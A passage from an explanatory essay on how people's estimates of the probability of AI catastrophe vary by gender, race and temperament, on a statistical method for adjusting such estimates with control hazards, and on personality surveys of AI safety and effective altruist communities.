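Whether to make that adjustment depends on why the two overlap. If a person's upbringing produces both, the lower figure is the better estimate of what anxiety does. If an anxious disposition led the person to egalitarian politics, the 0.03 that the adjustment removes is part of temperament's effect, and the adjustment has the same drawback as controlling for knowledge of AI.

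## Read differences by gender and race

Earlier American studies had found that white men, or some of them, rate most hazards as less dangerous than everyone else does. Psychologists call this the white male effect, and Kahan's team designed its 2007 survey to explain it. If the effect extends to AI, a man's low P(doom) or a woman's high one might partly reflect this group difference and not just what that person knows. The effect is well documented for older hazards in the United States. For AI, surveys find a gender gap in attitudes but little sign of one in judgments of how likely a catastrophe is.

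### The original surveys

The effect first appeared clearly in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994). Around the end of 1992, interviewers telephoned 1,512 Americans and asked them to rate the risk each of 25 hazards posed to the health of the American public, from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). The hazards included nuclear waste, pesticides, cigarettes, suntanning and floods.

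White men's ratings averaged about 2.8, white women's and nonwhite men's about 3.1, and nonwhite women's about 3.3. Being a white man correlated with lower ratings at 0.33, which corresponds to 11% of the variance. That correlation is slightly stronger than most of those between anxiety and judged likelihood described earlier. Controlling for education, income, age, politics, children at home and perceived control over health risks reduced the correlation only to 0.31.

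Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on just one hazard, stress. Flynn and colleagues took this as evidence against biological explanations, which should apply to women of every race. But the survey reached only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap between them.

To find out who was responsible for the effect, Flynn and colleagues set aside white men one at a time, starting with the lowest ratings, until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else in the survey. They set aside 246 of the 616 white men, or 40%, though later papers usually say 30% or a third. The table compares these 246 men with all the other respondents, including the remaining white men.

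| Characteristic or opinion | The 246 white men | All other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Has a college degree | 43% | 26% |
| Politically conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Trusts government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
| Trusts the experts who build, operate and regulate nuclear plants | 63% | 40% |
| Thinks the country has pushed equal rights too far | 43% | 31% |
| Opposes letting residents close a nuclear plant they think is badly run | 50% | 25% |

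These men may be less distinctive than they sound, because the same procedure would find a "low-risk subgroup" in any group with a below-average mean. Suppose white men's ratings followed the same bell curve as everyone else's, but shifted down by 0.7 standard deviations, which is roughly what a correlation of 0.33 implies. Removing the lowest 44% of white men would then make the average of the rest match everyone else's. The actual figure was 40%, so a general downward shift in white men's ratings would explain the data about as well as a fearless minority. The survey also included 124 women and nonwhite men who gave lower ratings than the highest in the subgroup.

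In *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) reported a new national survey in which white men again differed from other groups in their risk ratings, worldviews and trust. However, in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2005) note that Finucane's team found Asian men similar to white men on certain risks, and that another study found the same for Taiwanese-American men. The name "white male effect" may therefore be too narrow.

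### Power, identity, exposure and anxiety

Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk in the world because they create, manage and benefit from so much of it, while women and nonwhite men have less control. If so, the gap should shrink among people with similar power and similar trust in institutions. Income and education are poor measures of either, so the small effect of controlling for them does not rule out this explanation. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) tested the idea more directly by measuring how vulnerable people felt and whether they thought environmental dangers fell unfairly on some communities. According to Braman and colleagues, these perceptions play a role, but sex and race still predict risk ratings after researchers account for the perceptions.

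Sweden provides another test, because men and women are more equal there than in the United States. In a 2005 national survey of 1,472 people, Swedish men and women did not differ significantly in perceived risk, while people with foreign backgrounds gave higher ratings than natives. The researchers proposed renaming the "white male effect" the "societal inequality effect". But Olofsson and Öhman (2015), who combined that survey with one from 2008, found that Swedish men rated some kinds of risk lower than women did and others higher, differences that an overall average could hide. Sweden also differs from the United States in many other ways, so we would want results from many more countries before accepting inequality as the explanation.

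Kahan and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, argue that people dismiss a danger when taking it seriously would threaten activities that matter to their identity. For example, a man who gains respect through industry or hunting has a reason to doubt that factories or guns are dangerous. If so, the gap should depend on worldview, and egalitarian white men should not be unusually relaxed about these hazards. Braman and colleagues report that sex and race affected risk perceptions only in combination with worldview, as the theory predicts. The theory explains suntanning less well, though it was one of the hazards on which white men differed most from everyone else in 1994, because it is hard to see whose identity would depend on it.

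People may also rate risks higher because they face more of them. In the 1994 study, 45% of white respondents said there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* tested this explanation by surveying residents of a single region, "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans. Women and Black residents still saw environmental risks as more serious, and white men who were willing to accept risk accounted for much of the difference. Regional differences in exposure therefore don't explain the gap, although some neighbourhoods may be much closer to the factories than others.

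Anxiety could explain only a small part of the gender gap in risk ratings. In a 2008 comparison of 55 countries by David Schmitt and colleagues, women scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism. If neuroticism correlates at 0.3 with risk ratings, this would make women's ratings about 0.12 standard deviations higher. The gap in the 1994 survey was about 0.6 standard deviations, five times as large. Researchers could test this by measuring anxiety and controlling for it, but Flynn and colleagues did not report doing so. Schmitt's team also found that gender differences in personality were, if anything, larger in more equal countries, so if anxiety caused the gap, we would not expect a smaller one in Sweden.

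### Women's and men's views of AI

In January 2026, the journal *PNAS Nexus* published the most detailed study of the gender gap on AI, by Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and three colleagues. The data come from a YouGov online panel surveyed in November 2023, according to Caltech, where one of the five works. The results below are from The Brighter Side of News' article *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*.

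The 3,049 American and Canadian participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women's average rating was 4.87, about 11% higher than men's 4.38, which Euronews (2026) misreported as women being about 11% more likely to say the risks outweighed the benefits. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.7, a randomly chosen woman would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time.

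To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked participants to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two options are worth the same on average, so choosing the certain money indicates a dislike of risk. More women than men chose the certain $1,000. Men and women who preferred the gamble rated AI similarly. A clear gender gap appeared only among people who took the certain money. This may be because a single choice is a crude measure of risk aversion, and the women who took the money may have been more cautious than the men who did.

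Risk aversion is a preference, not an estimate of probability, so being cautious gives a person no reason to state a higher P(doom). People may still confuse the two when they answer a survey.

*Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) explains that the team used education and occupation as rough measures of exposure to economic harm from AI. Among people without a university degree, women were more exposed than men because of the jobs they tended to hold. Less educated people rated AI as riskier, but women still gave higher ratings than men with the same level of education. Fortune (2026) adds that this was true both of women whose jobs AI could complement and of those whose jobs it could automate. Exposure can therefore explain only part of the gap.

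The study also included an experiment in which participants read about a company considering generative AI. The stated probability that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed ranged from 100% down to 30%. At 100%, men and women supported adoption equally. At 30%, women's support averaged 2.63 out of 5 and men's 2.98. Women in the study evidently did not object to AI in general, but uncertainty reduced their support more. Because participants were given the probability, the experiment shows that men and women respond differently to the same odds, not that women would estimate worse odds themselves.

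More recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 American adults in February.

| Answer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect society negatively over the next 20 years | 43% | 36% |
| AI will affect society positively | 11% | 22% |
| AI will affect them personally in a negative way | 33% | 27% |
| AI will affect them personally in a positive way | 17% | 29% |
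| AI is advancing too quickly | 68% | 58% |
| Has heard a lot about AI | 41% | 55% |
| Ever uses chatbots | 47% | 50% |

Men and women differ more in whether they expect AI to do good than in whether they expect it to do harm. In the *PNAS Nexus* study, women were also more likely than men to doubt AI's benefits when they answered in their own words. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe concern only harm, so they may differ less by gender than answers to questions that ask people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits.

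Lack of experience with AI is becoming a less convincing explanation for the gender difference in views. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. That gap has almost closed, though men are still more likely to use chatbots daily. Pew Research Center reports that the difference in views also appears among AI experts. Flynn and colleagues cited a similar finding that women physical scientists rated nuclear technologies as riskier than their male counterparts did.

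### Whether women give higher probabilities of catastrophe

The public poll by Rethink Priorities in April 2023 comes closest to answering this. Participants rated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50 years by choosing a phrase such as "not at all likely" or "moderately likely". According to the published account, men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to oppose a pause in AI research, and women expected more harm from AI. For extinction, the account reports only that older people thought it less likely. A gender gap as large as the one on the pause would probably have been worth mentioning, but its omission is only weak evidence that there was none.

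Women in the poll were also more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, which could offset a greater fear of what such an AI would do. Suppose a man thinks there is a 70% chance of superhuman AI and a 5% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrived, while a woman says 50% and 7%. Both put the chance of extinction by this route at 3.5%, so a poll that asked only for that figure would miss their disagreement about how likely superhuman AI is and how dangerous it would be.

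Two studies of worries about AI point to a small gap at most:

- In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 51% of the 1,400 people who named loss of human agency as a risk of AI, and 54% of the 232 who considered AI a big risk to society. If about half of all the participants were women, neither figure is far from what one would expect with no gap.
- In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, women scored 3.10 on fear of a "cybernetic revolt" and men 2.95, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations among 1,151 people. Men scored higher on anxiety about losing their jobs to AI and about interacting with it.

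A general tendency to be anxious should have raised women's scores on all three kinds of anxiety. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, a survey of 335 adults, Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) found that women reported more AI anxiety. But a general score like theirs can combine worries that are stronger in women with worries that are stronger in men.

Nobody appears to have published experts' probabilities of AI extinction separately for men and women. The best source for this comparison would be the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 people answered the relevant question. If one in ten of them were women, the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, which is 0.5 in log-odds if the standard deviation is 2. The XPT had too few AI specialists for a useful comparison.

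The white male effect could be reversed for AI. The 246 men who gave low risk ratings in 1994 were unusually willing to trust experts and institutions, which gave them a reason to be calm about nuclear power. But Hinton and Amodei both put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more, so someone who trusts authority has reason to give a fairly high figure. AI safety groups, which produce some of the highest estimates, are also mostly male.

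### Race and views of AI

There is less evidence on race. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites an earlier survey in which Black respondents were less likely than others to choose an AI system over a human provider. Their answers concern trust in a particular service and reveal little about how likely they think extinction is.

In an international poll, people who had experienced discrimination were more likely than others to have an opinion on whether AI would mostly help or harm, but they were hardly more pessimistic. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* reports that 35% of them thought AI would mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years and 35% thought it would mostly help. Among everyone else, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results give little support to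 the idea that being treated unfairly makes people see more danger.

The University of Michigan's *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports more negative attitudes among women, gender minorities and disabled people, especially those who are neurodivergent or have mental health conditions. Anxiety might contribute to that last result, but so might bad experiences with automated systems.

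The 1994 results are a poor basis for guessing how P(doom) differs by race. Of the 214 people whom Flynn and colleagues classed as nonwhite, 113 were Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and only 15 Asian. An average for such a mixed group is weak evidence of any member's views on nuclear power in 1992, and even weaker evidence of views on AI now.

### What to do with a person's gender or race

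As with anxiety, a gap between two groups does not show which is mistaken. Later evidence allows a rough check for some hazards on the 1994 list. Only 56% of white men called cigarettes a high health risk, and 10% said so of radon, a major cause of lung cancer. Other respondents chose "high risk" more often for both, and on cigarettes they were clearly closer to the truth. But they also chose it more often for computer screens, which have not turned out to be a serious health danger. Neither group was closer to the truth on every hazard, and nobody can run the same check on AI extinction.

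Adjusting someone's estimate because of their gender is unsound even if men's and women's estimates differ on average. Suppose women's log-odds of an AI catastrophe were on average 0.3 higher than men's, with 0.1 of this due to anxiety and 0.2 due to experience of how companies use AI. Subtracting the whole 0.3 from the log-odds of a woman's 5% estimate would reduce it to 3.8%, while subtracting only the 0.1 due to anxiety would reduce it to 4.5%. The larger adjustment would discard what she had learned at work, which may be relevant to whether companies will deploy AI carefully. And if she is calmer than the average man, even the smaller adjustment is in the wrong direction.

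A white man who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1% may do so because of trust in institutions, a calm temperament or a good argument, and his gender and race do not show which. An assessor should ask him directly about his trust in institutions and his estimates for other hazards, and give him an anxiety questionnaire. Also correcting for gender would then probably count some of the same influences twice.

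Gender matters slightly more when comparing whole surveys. If women's log-odds were 0.4 higher on average, a survey with 50% women would have mean log-odds 0.16 higher than one with 10% women. The gender mix is therefore worth checking when two surveys nearly agree, but a difference of 0.16 is less than a tenth of the 2.1 gap between the XPT's AI experts and its superforecasters.

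## Adjust the AI figure using control hazards

A person's own estimates for other hazards are a better basis for correcting their P(doom) than a group average. If those estimates all run high, a general tendency to give high estimates probably accounts for part of the AI figure, and an assessor can try to estimate that part and subtract it. The hard part is finding the slope, which is how much people's AI estimates rise, on average, as their estimates for other hazards rise.

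### Negative controls, marker variables and vignettes

The idea comes from fields that have had more time to find its faults. In 2006, epidemiologists were arguing about whether vaccinated people had less flu because of the vaccine or because they were healthier to begin with. Reilly (2024) describes a study that tested this. People who got the vaccine already had a lower risk of flu before vaccination, and the vaccine also seemed to protect them against injuries. A flu vaccine cannot prevent injuries, so something else about the vaccinated people must have been lowering their risk.

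In studies of flu vaccines, epidemiologists call injury a negative control outcome because it is open to the same biases as flu but the vaccine cannot affect it. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) presents such outcomes as a tool for detecting bias in studies without random assignment. For P(doom), the matching control is an estimate that the person's disposition and response habits also affect but that facts about AI should not, such as the chance of dying from a wasp sting.

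Removing a bias requires stronger assumptions than detecting one. If vaccinated people had 20% fewer injuries than unvaccinated people, that would show the two groups differed. Using the same 20% to correct the flu result would assume that the difference protects equally against flu and injuries, and there is no particular reason it should.

Survey researchers have a similar method for questionnaires in which people's answering habits make unrelated answers correlate. *Method Variance and Marker Variables* (2010) reviews the version introduced by Lindell and Whitney, which uses a marker variable, a question with no theoretical connection to the others. If the marker correlates with another answer at m, the researcher treats m as the product of habit and corrects the correlation of interest, r:

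**corrected r = (r − m) / (1 − m)**

If anxiety correlates at 0.25 with stated probabilities of AI extinction and at 0.10 with estimates of the chance that a newborn is an identical twin, the corrected correlation is (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.17. This correction is valid only if the marker, here the twin estimate, has no real relationship to anxiety. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* (2014), a review of 398 articles and 41 dissertations that used markers, found that researchers were choosing inappropriate ones and not reporting enough about their choice.

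A third method deals with people who use the same scale differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites Amartya Sen's observation that Kerala has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state and the highest rate of reported illness. Americans report even more illness. Presumably people in healthier places call themselves ill with milder symptoms.

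King and colleagues correct for differences in how people use a rating scale by having them rate several fictional characters as well as themselves. In one example, people rate how much say each person has in getting the government to deal with problems. All the characters lack clean drinking water, but Alison's neighbours are about to vote in a candidate who has promised to fix it, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence. Because the characters' situations are the same for every respondent, anyone who thinks Moses has "some say" is using the scale generously, and the researchers can correct that person's self-rating.

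The correction assumes that people apply the scale to themselves as they do to the characters, and that everyone understands the characters' situations in the same way.

Control hazards could also be fictional ones described in vignettes, which would avoid the problem that people know different things about real hazards. An assessor could describe a fictional dam, say that 3 of the 400 dams of its type have failed in the past fifty years, add that inspectors found cracks last spring and disagree about how serious they are, and ask for the chance that it fails within ten years. Everyone would have nearly the same evidence, so differences between their answers would mostly reflect how they turn evidence into a number. A civil engineer would still infer more from the cracks than a librarian, and some people may be more careless about an imaginary dam than about the end of humanity.

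### The procedure

1. Choose five to ten control hazards with no causal path to AI. Road deaths, insect stings and volcanic eruptions qualify. Nuclear war and natural pandemics do only if people are told to assume that nobody builds powerful AI.
2. Ask about them in the same format as the AI question, because a change of format can move an answer further than temperament does.
3. Convert all the answers to log-odds and average the person's answers for the controls.
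4. Put the same questions to a reference group, and fit a straight line that predicts each member's log-odds for AI from their control average. The steepness of this line is the slope.
5. Subtract the part of the person's AI figure that goes with their unusually high or low control average:

**adjusted AI log-odds = stated AI log-odds − slope × (person's control average − group's control average)**

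The assessor should settle the list of controls before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is tempting to drop any hazard that gives an inconvenient result. Checking each control against the average of the others doesn't help. King and colleagues point out that this is internally inconsistent when survey researchers do it, since they treat each question as suspect when testing it but then use it as part of the standard for testing the others.

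### One case worked through

Suppose that a reference group's median is 2% for AI extinction and 1% for the controls, and that someone says 20% and 4%. (The 4% is the probability that corresponds to the average of their log-odds for the controls.)

| | Person | Group | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20% (−1.39) | 2% (−3.89) | +2.51 |
| Controls | 4% (−3.18) | 1% (−4.60) | +1.42 |

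With a slope of 0.6, the amount to subtract is 0.6 × 1.42, or 0.85. This lowers the person's log-odds for AI from −1.39 to −2.24, a probability of about 9.7%. About a third of the person's original difference of 2.51 from the group is associated with their general tendency. The rest is either specific to AI or noise.

| Slope | Amount subtracted | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 14% |
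| 0.6 | 0.85 | 9.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.42 | 5.7% |

The person's answers are the same in every row. Depending only on the slope, the adjusted figure can be close to the one they stated or less than a third of it.

The same steps raise the AI figure of someone whose estimates all run low. If a person gives 0.1% for AI and 0.2% for the controls, their control average is 1.62 below the group's. A slope of 0.6 raises their AI figure to 0.26%, and a slope of 1.0 raises it to 0.5%.

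The formula doesn't use the group's median for AI. Comparing the adjusted figure with that median shows how unusual the person still is, but it doesn't change the figure. Someone with ordinary estimates for the control hazards keeps their 20% for AI, even though the group's median is 2%.

### Where a slope would come from

The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation between the AI estimates and the control average, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations. The XPT provides rough values for this ratio. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that the 95th percentile of participants' annual risk of AI extinction was 489,000 times the 5th percentile. The 95th percentile was about 5,800 times the 5th for nuclear extinction, and 66,500 times the 5th for natural extinction excluding pathogens.

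If the answers follow a bell curve, those spreads imply standard deviations in log-odds of about 4 for AI, 2.6 for nuclear war and 3.4 for natural causes. The AI figure is twice the standard deviation of 2 assumed in earlier examples, so any given correlation with a trait would shift estimates twice as far in a group like this.

With nuclear war as the only control, the slope would be about 1.5 times the correlation. A correlation of 0.2 would give a slope of 0.3, 0.4 would give 0.6, and 0.65 would give 1.0. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a high correlation across topics, which suggests that a slope of 0.3 is too low for that group but does little to decide between 0.6 and 1.0.

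Estimating the slope precisely also requires a fairly large group. With a correlation of 0.4 and 160 people, the slope's 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.8, which would adjust a stated 20% to between 7% and 12%. With 30 people, about the number of AI specialists in the XPT, the interval would run from 0.1 to 1.1, and the adjusted figure would be between 5% and 18%.

Answers of exactly zero also cause a problem. Grilo counted 7 zeros among 163 forecasts for AI extinction and 10 among 161 for nuclear extinction, most of them from superforecasters. Leaving out the people who answered zero would probably make the slope too shallow, since someone who says zero to both is an extreme case of a general tendency to give low figures. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number could make the slope much too steep. The best solution is a statistical model that treats a zero as some value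 below the smallest number the person was willing to write.

The best-known P(doom) figures, including the XPT medians and the results of the AI researchers' survey, are all unadjusted. Someone may have published such a correction for AI somewhere less obvious, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the XPT don't give a slope. For now, an assessor has to assume a slope and should report the adjusted figure for several different slopes. In the worked case, a range of 6% to 14%, against 20% unadjusted, is defensible, but a figure as precise as 9.7% is not.

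### Adjusting too much

The procedure subtracts everything that AI estimates share with the controls, whether or not it comes from temperament. Distrust of institutions, for example, may rest on good evidence. If such distrust accounts for half of the person's excess on the controls, only the other half should be attributed to temperament, and with a slope of 0.6 their 20% should fall to 14% rather than 9.7%. If it accounts for the whole excess, the 20% should not be adjusted.

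Repeating the calculation with only eruptions and asteroids as controls would reveal this mistake, because most of the person's excess would disappear. If the reference group's slope also drops, the original slope reflected a shared belief as well as a shared disposition.

Hazards that AI could make worse cause a more serious error, because the adjustment then removes part of a person's opinion about AI. Suppose one of three controls is an engineered pandemic, and someone puts it at 8% because they expect AI to help people design pathogens, but gives the group's usual 1% for the other two. Their control average is then 0.72 above the group's in log-odds, and with a slope of 0.6 their AI figure falls from 20% to 14%, although they show no general tendency to overestimate. Telling them to assume that nobody builds powerful AI should bring the pandemic answer down to around 1%.

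### Adjusting too little

A few estimates measure a general tendency badly, just as a short questionnaire measures anxiety badly. Suppose that AI and all the controls have loadings of 0.6 on the general factor and equal standard deviations. The factor then accounts for 36% of the variance in AI estimates, but the average of five controls accounts for only about 27%. That average correlates with the factor at 0.86, so it correlates with the AI estimates at 0.6 × 0.86 = 0.52, which gives 0.27 when squared.

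The number of controls also changes the slope. In the last column, the person's control average is 1.42 above the group's, as in the worked case.

| Number of controls | Share of AI variance recovered | Slope | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.36 | 13% |
| 3 | 23% | 0.63 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.74 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.85 | 7.0% |
| Unlimited | 36% | 1.00 | 5.7% |

A high average over ten hazards is good evidence that a person generally gives high estimates, so the adjustment should be larger than for a single equally high estimate, which could be a quirk. A slope estimated with ten controls is therefore too steep for a person who answered only one or two.

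Even with the right slope, the result for an individual is rough. If the standard deviation of log-odds is 2, the amount subtracted for general tendency has an error of about 0.6 with five controls. For the person in the table, there is about a two-in-three chance that a perfect measurement of that tendency would put the adjusted figure between 4.5% and 14%. In a group as spread out as the XPT, the error would be twice as large.

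Researchers can check a whole group for under-adjustment by leaving one control out of the adjustment, choosing one that has nothing in common with AI, such as road deaths. If the adjusted AI figures still correlate with that control across the group, they still contain some of the general tendency. The researchers would then need to add more controls or ask about the same ones again on a second day.

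### Fear or calm about AI alone

Adjusting for control hazards can't correct for feelings that apply only to AI. Someone may be relaxed about plane crashes and nuclear war but have dreaded intelligent machines since childhood. Their estimates for the controls are ordinary, so the adjustment leaves their 20% for AI unchanged. If the dread has doubled their odds, they would have said 11% based on the evidence alone. Someone who has put their savings into AI companies may instead give too low a figure, such as 0.1%, because they would rather not think about what could go wrong. If their estimates for the controls are ordinary, the adjustment won't change that figure either.

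Someone who has learned something about AI that others have not would also give an unusual AI figure and ordinary figures for the control hazards. Adding more control hazards won't show whether the AI figure comes from knowledge or dread. Asking for the person's reasons might, and so might asking about a machine that nobody expects to destroy the world, such as the driverless trains suggested earlier.

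### A different reference group

The adjusted figure estimates what the person would have said if they had the reference group's typical disposition, and groups differ a lot. The next table uses three possible reference groups from the XPT and the public survey that ran alongside it, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. In every row, the person gives a 20% chance of AI extinction and a 1% chance of nuclear extinction, and the slope is 0.6.

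| Reference group | Group's median for nuclear extinction by 2100 | Adjusted AI figure |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.074% | 5% |
| Nuclear experts | 0.55% | 15% |
| College graduates, answering in percent | 2% | 28% |

The person seems alarmist beside the superforecasters and unusually calm beside the graduates. The graduates' median is suspect, because they put nuclear extinction at 1% by 2030 and only 2% by 2100, so they seem to have chosen the smallest whole numbers. The assessor can use a few control hazards with good statistics to check whether a group overstates or understates everyday dangers. If the group's median for deaths from stings is ten times too high, the assessor should find another group or compare the person's answers for those hazards with the statistics instead.

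Control hazards can't reveal an error that a group makes only about AI. XPT participants, for example, underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to reach on three benchmarks, and superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. A group can be well calibrated about volcanoes and still have too low a median for AI. A low median wouldn't change the person's adjusted figure, because the formula doesn't use it, but it would make the person look more eccentric than they are.

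### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The same reasoning applies to groups. In the XPT, AI experts put the odds of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. If a general difference in temperament explains this gap, the experts' estimates for other hazards should be higher by a similar factor.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio of odds | Gap in log-odds |
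|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI) | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% (nuclear) | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.7% (existential risk in general) | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.19% (other fields) | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% (AI) | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% (nuclear) | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% (other fields) | 2.1 | 0.7 |

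Natural disasters would be the cleanest control, but the gap can't be calculated from Hadshar's summary, which gives only the superforecasters' median for extinction from non-human causes (0.0043%).

The first two rows suggest that a general difference explains nearly all of the gap on AI, but a proper control has to come from the same people. The AI experts should be among the 44 experts from other fields who made nuclear forecasts, and that group's gap with the superforecasters was only 0.9. If the AI experts were typical of the group, a general difference would explain at most 0.9 of their 2.1 gap on AI, even with a slope of 1.0. After that adjustment, they would still give AI extinction about three times the superforecasters' odds, or 4.6 times with a slope of 0.6.

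For catastrophe, subtracting the nuclear gap of 0.7 from the AI gap of 1.8 again leaves a factor of three. This comparison is fairer in one respect. Superforecasters are more comfortable than experts with tiny probabilities, which probably widens the gaps for extinction but matters less for catastrophe, where most of the figures are several percent. For extinction by 2030, where the medians are smallest, the experts' odds were 20 times the superforecasters' for nuclear extinction and 200 times for AI extinction.

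So a general difference, whether in temperament or in the use of small numbers, may explain roughly a third to a half of the gap on AI. The rest needs an explanation that involves AI. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful it will become this century. His account is in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

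A difference in temperament does not explain some of the other forecasts well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected more nuclear warheads and more nuclear-armed countries than the experts did, but thought nuclear war less likely. If they were simply less inclined to expect trouble, they should have given lower figures for all three. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of a war. That would explain why they were further apart on nuclear extinction than on nuclear catastrophe.

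Astral Codex Ten argues that the groups agreed wherever past data were clear and disagreed only about events that had never happened. If so, disposition might still matter, but only where there is little evidence, and control hazards with good statistics would miss most of its effect. But the agreement looks less impressive on the log-odds scale. On natural plagues, one of the examples of agreement, experts answered 8% and superforecasters 4%, the same twofold difference as on nuclear catastrophe, which counts as unprecedented.

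A question about AI itself can also serve as a control. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 200 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also reports both groups' estimates for the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms from AI, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds, compared with more than 5 for the narrower question. Since the sceptics were willing to assign a 30% chance to severe harm, an optimistic temperament is a poor explanation for their low figure for 2100.

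## Account for who joins the groups that give estimates

Many of the figures quoted at the start come from three overlapping groups. AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI from causing disasters. Effective altruists look for the ways to do the most good, and many have concluded that reducing the risk of extinction is one of them. Rationalists are a community that grew around the forum LessWrong and is interested in reasoning and its errors. Temperament could influence these groups' figures by affecting who joins, even if it doesn't affect how members judge the evidence.

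Temperament could affect who joins these groups in several ways. Anxious people may look for threats and find the groups that discuss them. People high in openness to experience, the personality trait that includes curiosity about unusual ideas, may be more willing to listen to someone who says software could end humanity. Calm or optimistic people may go to work for AI companies, or lose interest and do something else.

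The groups could also deter anxious people. A commenter on one personality survey pointed out that effective altruism asks people to accept a high risk of failure, and that many of its jobs depend on short-term grants. The commenter compared it to air traffic control, a job that can make people anxious but may attract calm people.

### Whether these groups are high in neuroticism

Surveys have compared members' personality scores with those of other people four times, and the results conflict.

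| Group and year | People with a neuroticism score | Neuroticism | Openness | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers, 2012 | 449 | Lower | Higher | Others who took the same online test |
| Effective altruists, 2018 | 1,508 | Lower among men | No clear difference | An online study of musical taste |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | about 250 | Higher | Higher | Apparently Brazilians only |
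| AI alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | Higher | Higher | Apparently Brazilians only |

The LessWrong readers averaged the 37th percentile for neuroticism and the 61st for openness. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts them about half a standard deviation below other test-takers on neuroticism. Because 89% of the readers were men, the gender difference in neuroticism described earlier should put them about 0.16 standard deviations below an evenly mixed group, which would explain a third of the gap. However, only 38% of survey respondents reported a score, and the survey's organiser did not trust the personality results.

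The 2018 survey of effective altruists compared respondents with others of the same sex and age group. Men in their twenties and thirties scored nearly 0.4 standard deviations below the norm on neuroticism. The survey measured the trait roughly, using only two items, "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable". But it had by far the largest sample, and a rough measure would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

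The evidence for high neuroticism comes from the technology company AE Studio. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that alignment researchers scored significantly above the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism. They suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports the same four differences for effective altruists.

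The comparison group makes these results hard to trust. AE Studio took its norms from a paper on the questionnaire whose sample seems to have included only people in Brazil, who may differ from the mostly English-speaking researchers in temperament or in how they use a rating scale. The researchers' high extraversion score also looks odd, because Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong, whose readers in 2012 averaged only the 30th percentile for extraversion. The researchers may be more outgoing than those readers, but an unsuitable norm could also explain why they scored high on so many traits.

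The sample was also 84% male, which should have lowered its neuroticism score, but most of the researchers were under 30, and younger adults tend to score higher.

AE Studio's survey sample may not represent the field well. One commenter quit the questionnaire because it was long, and expected the people who finished it to be junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers in the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

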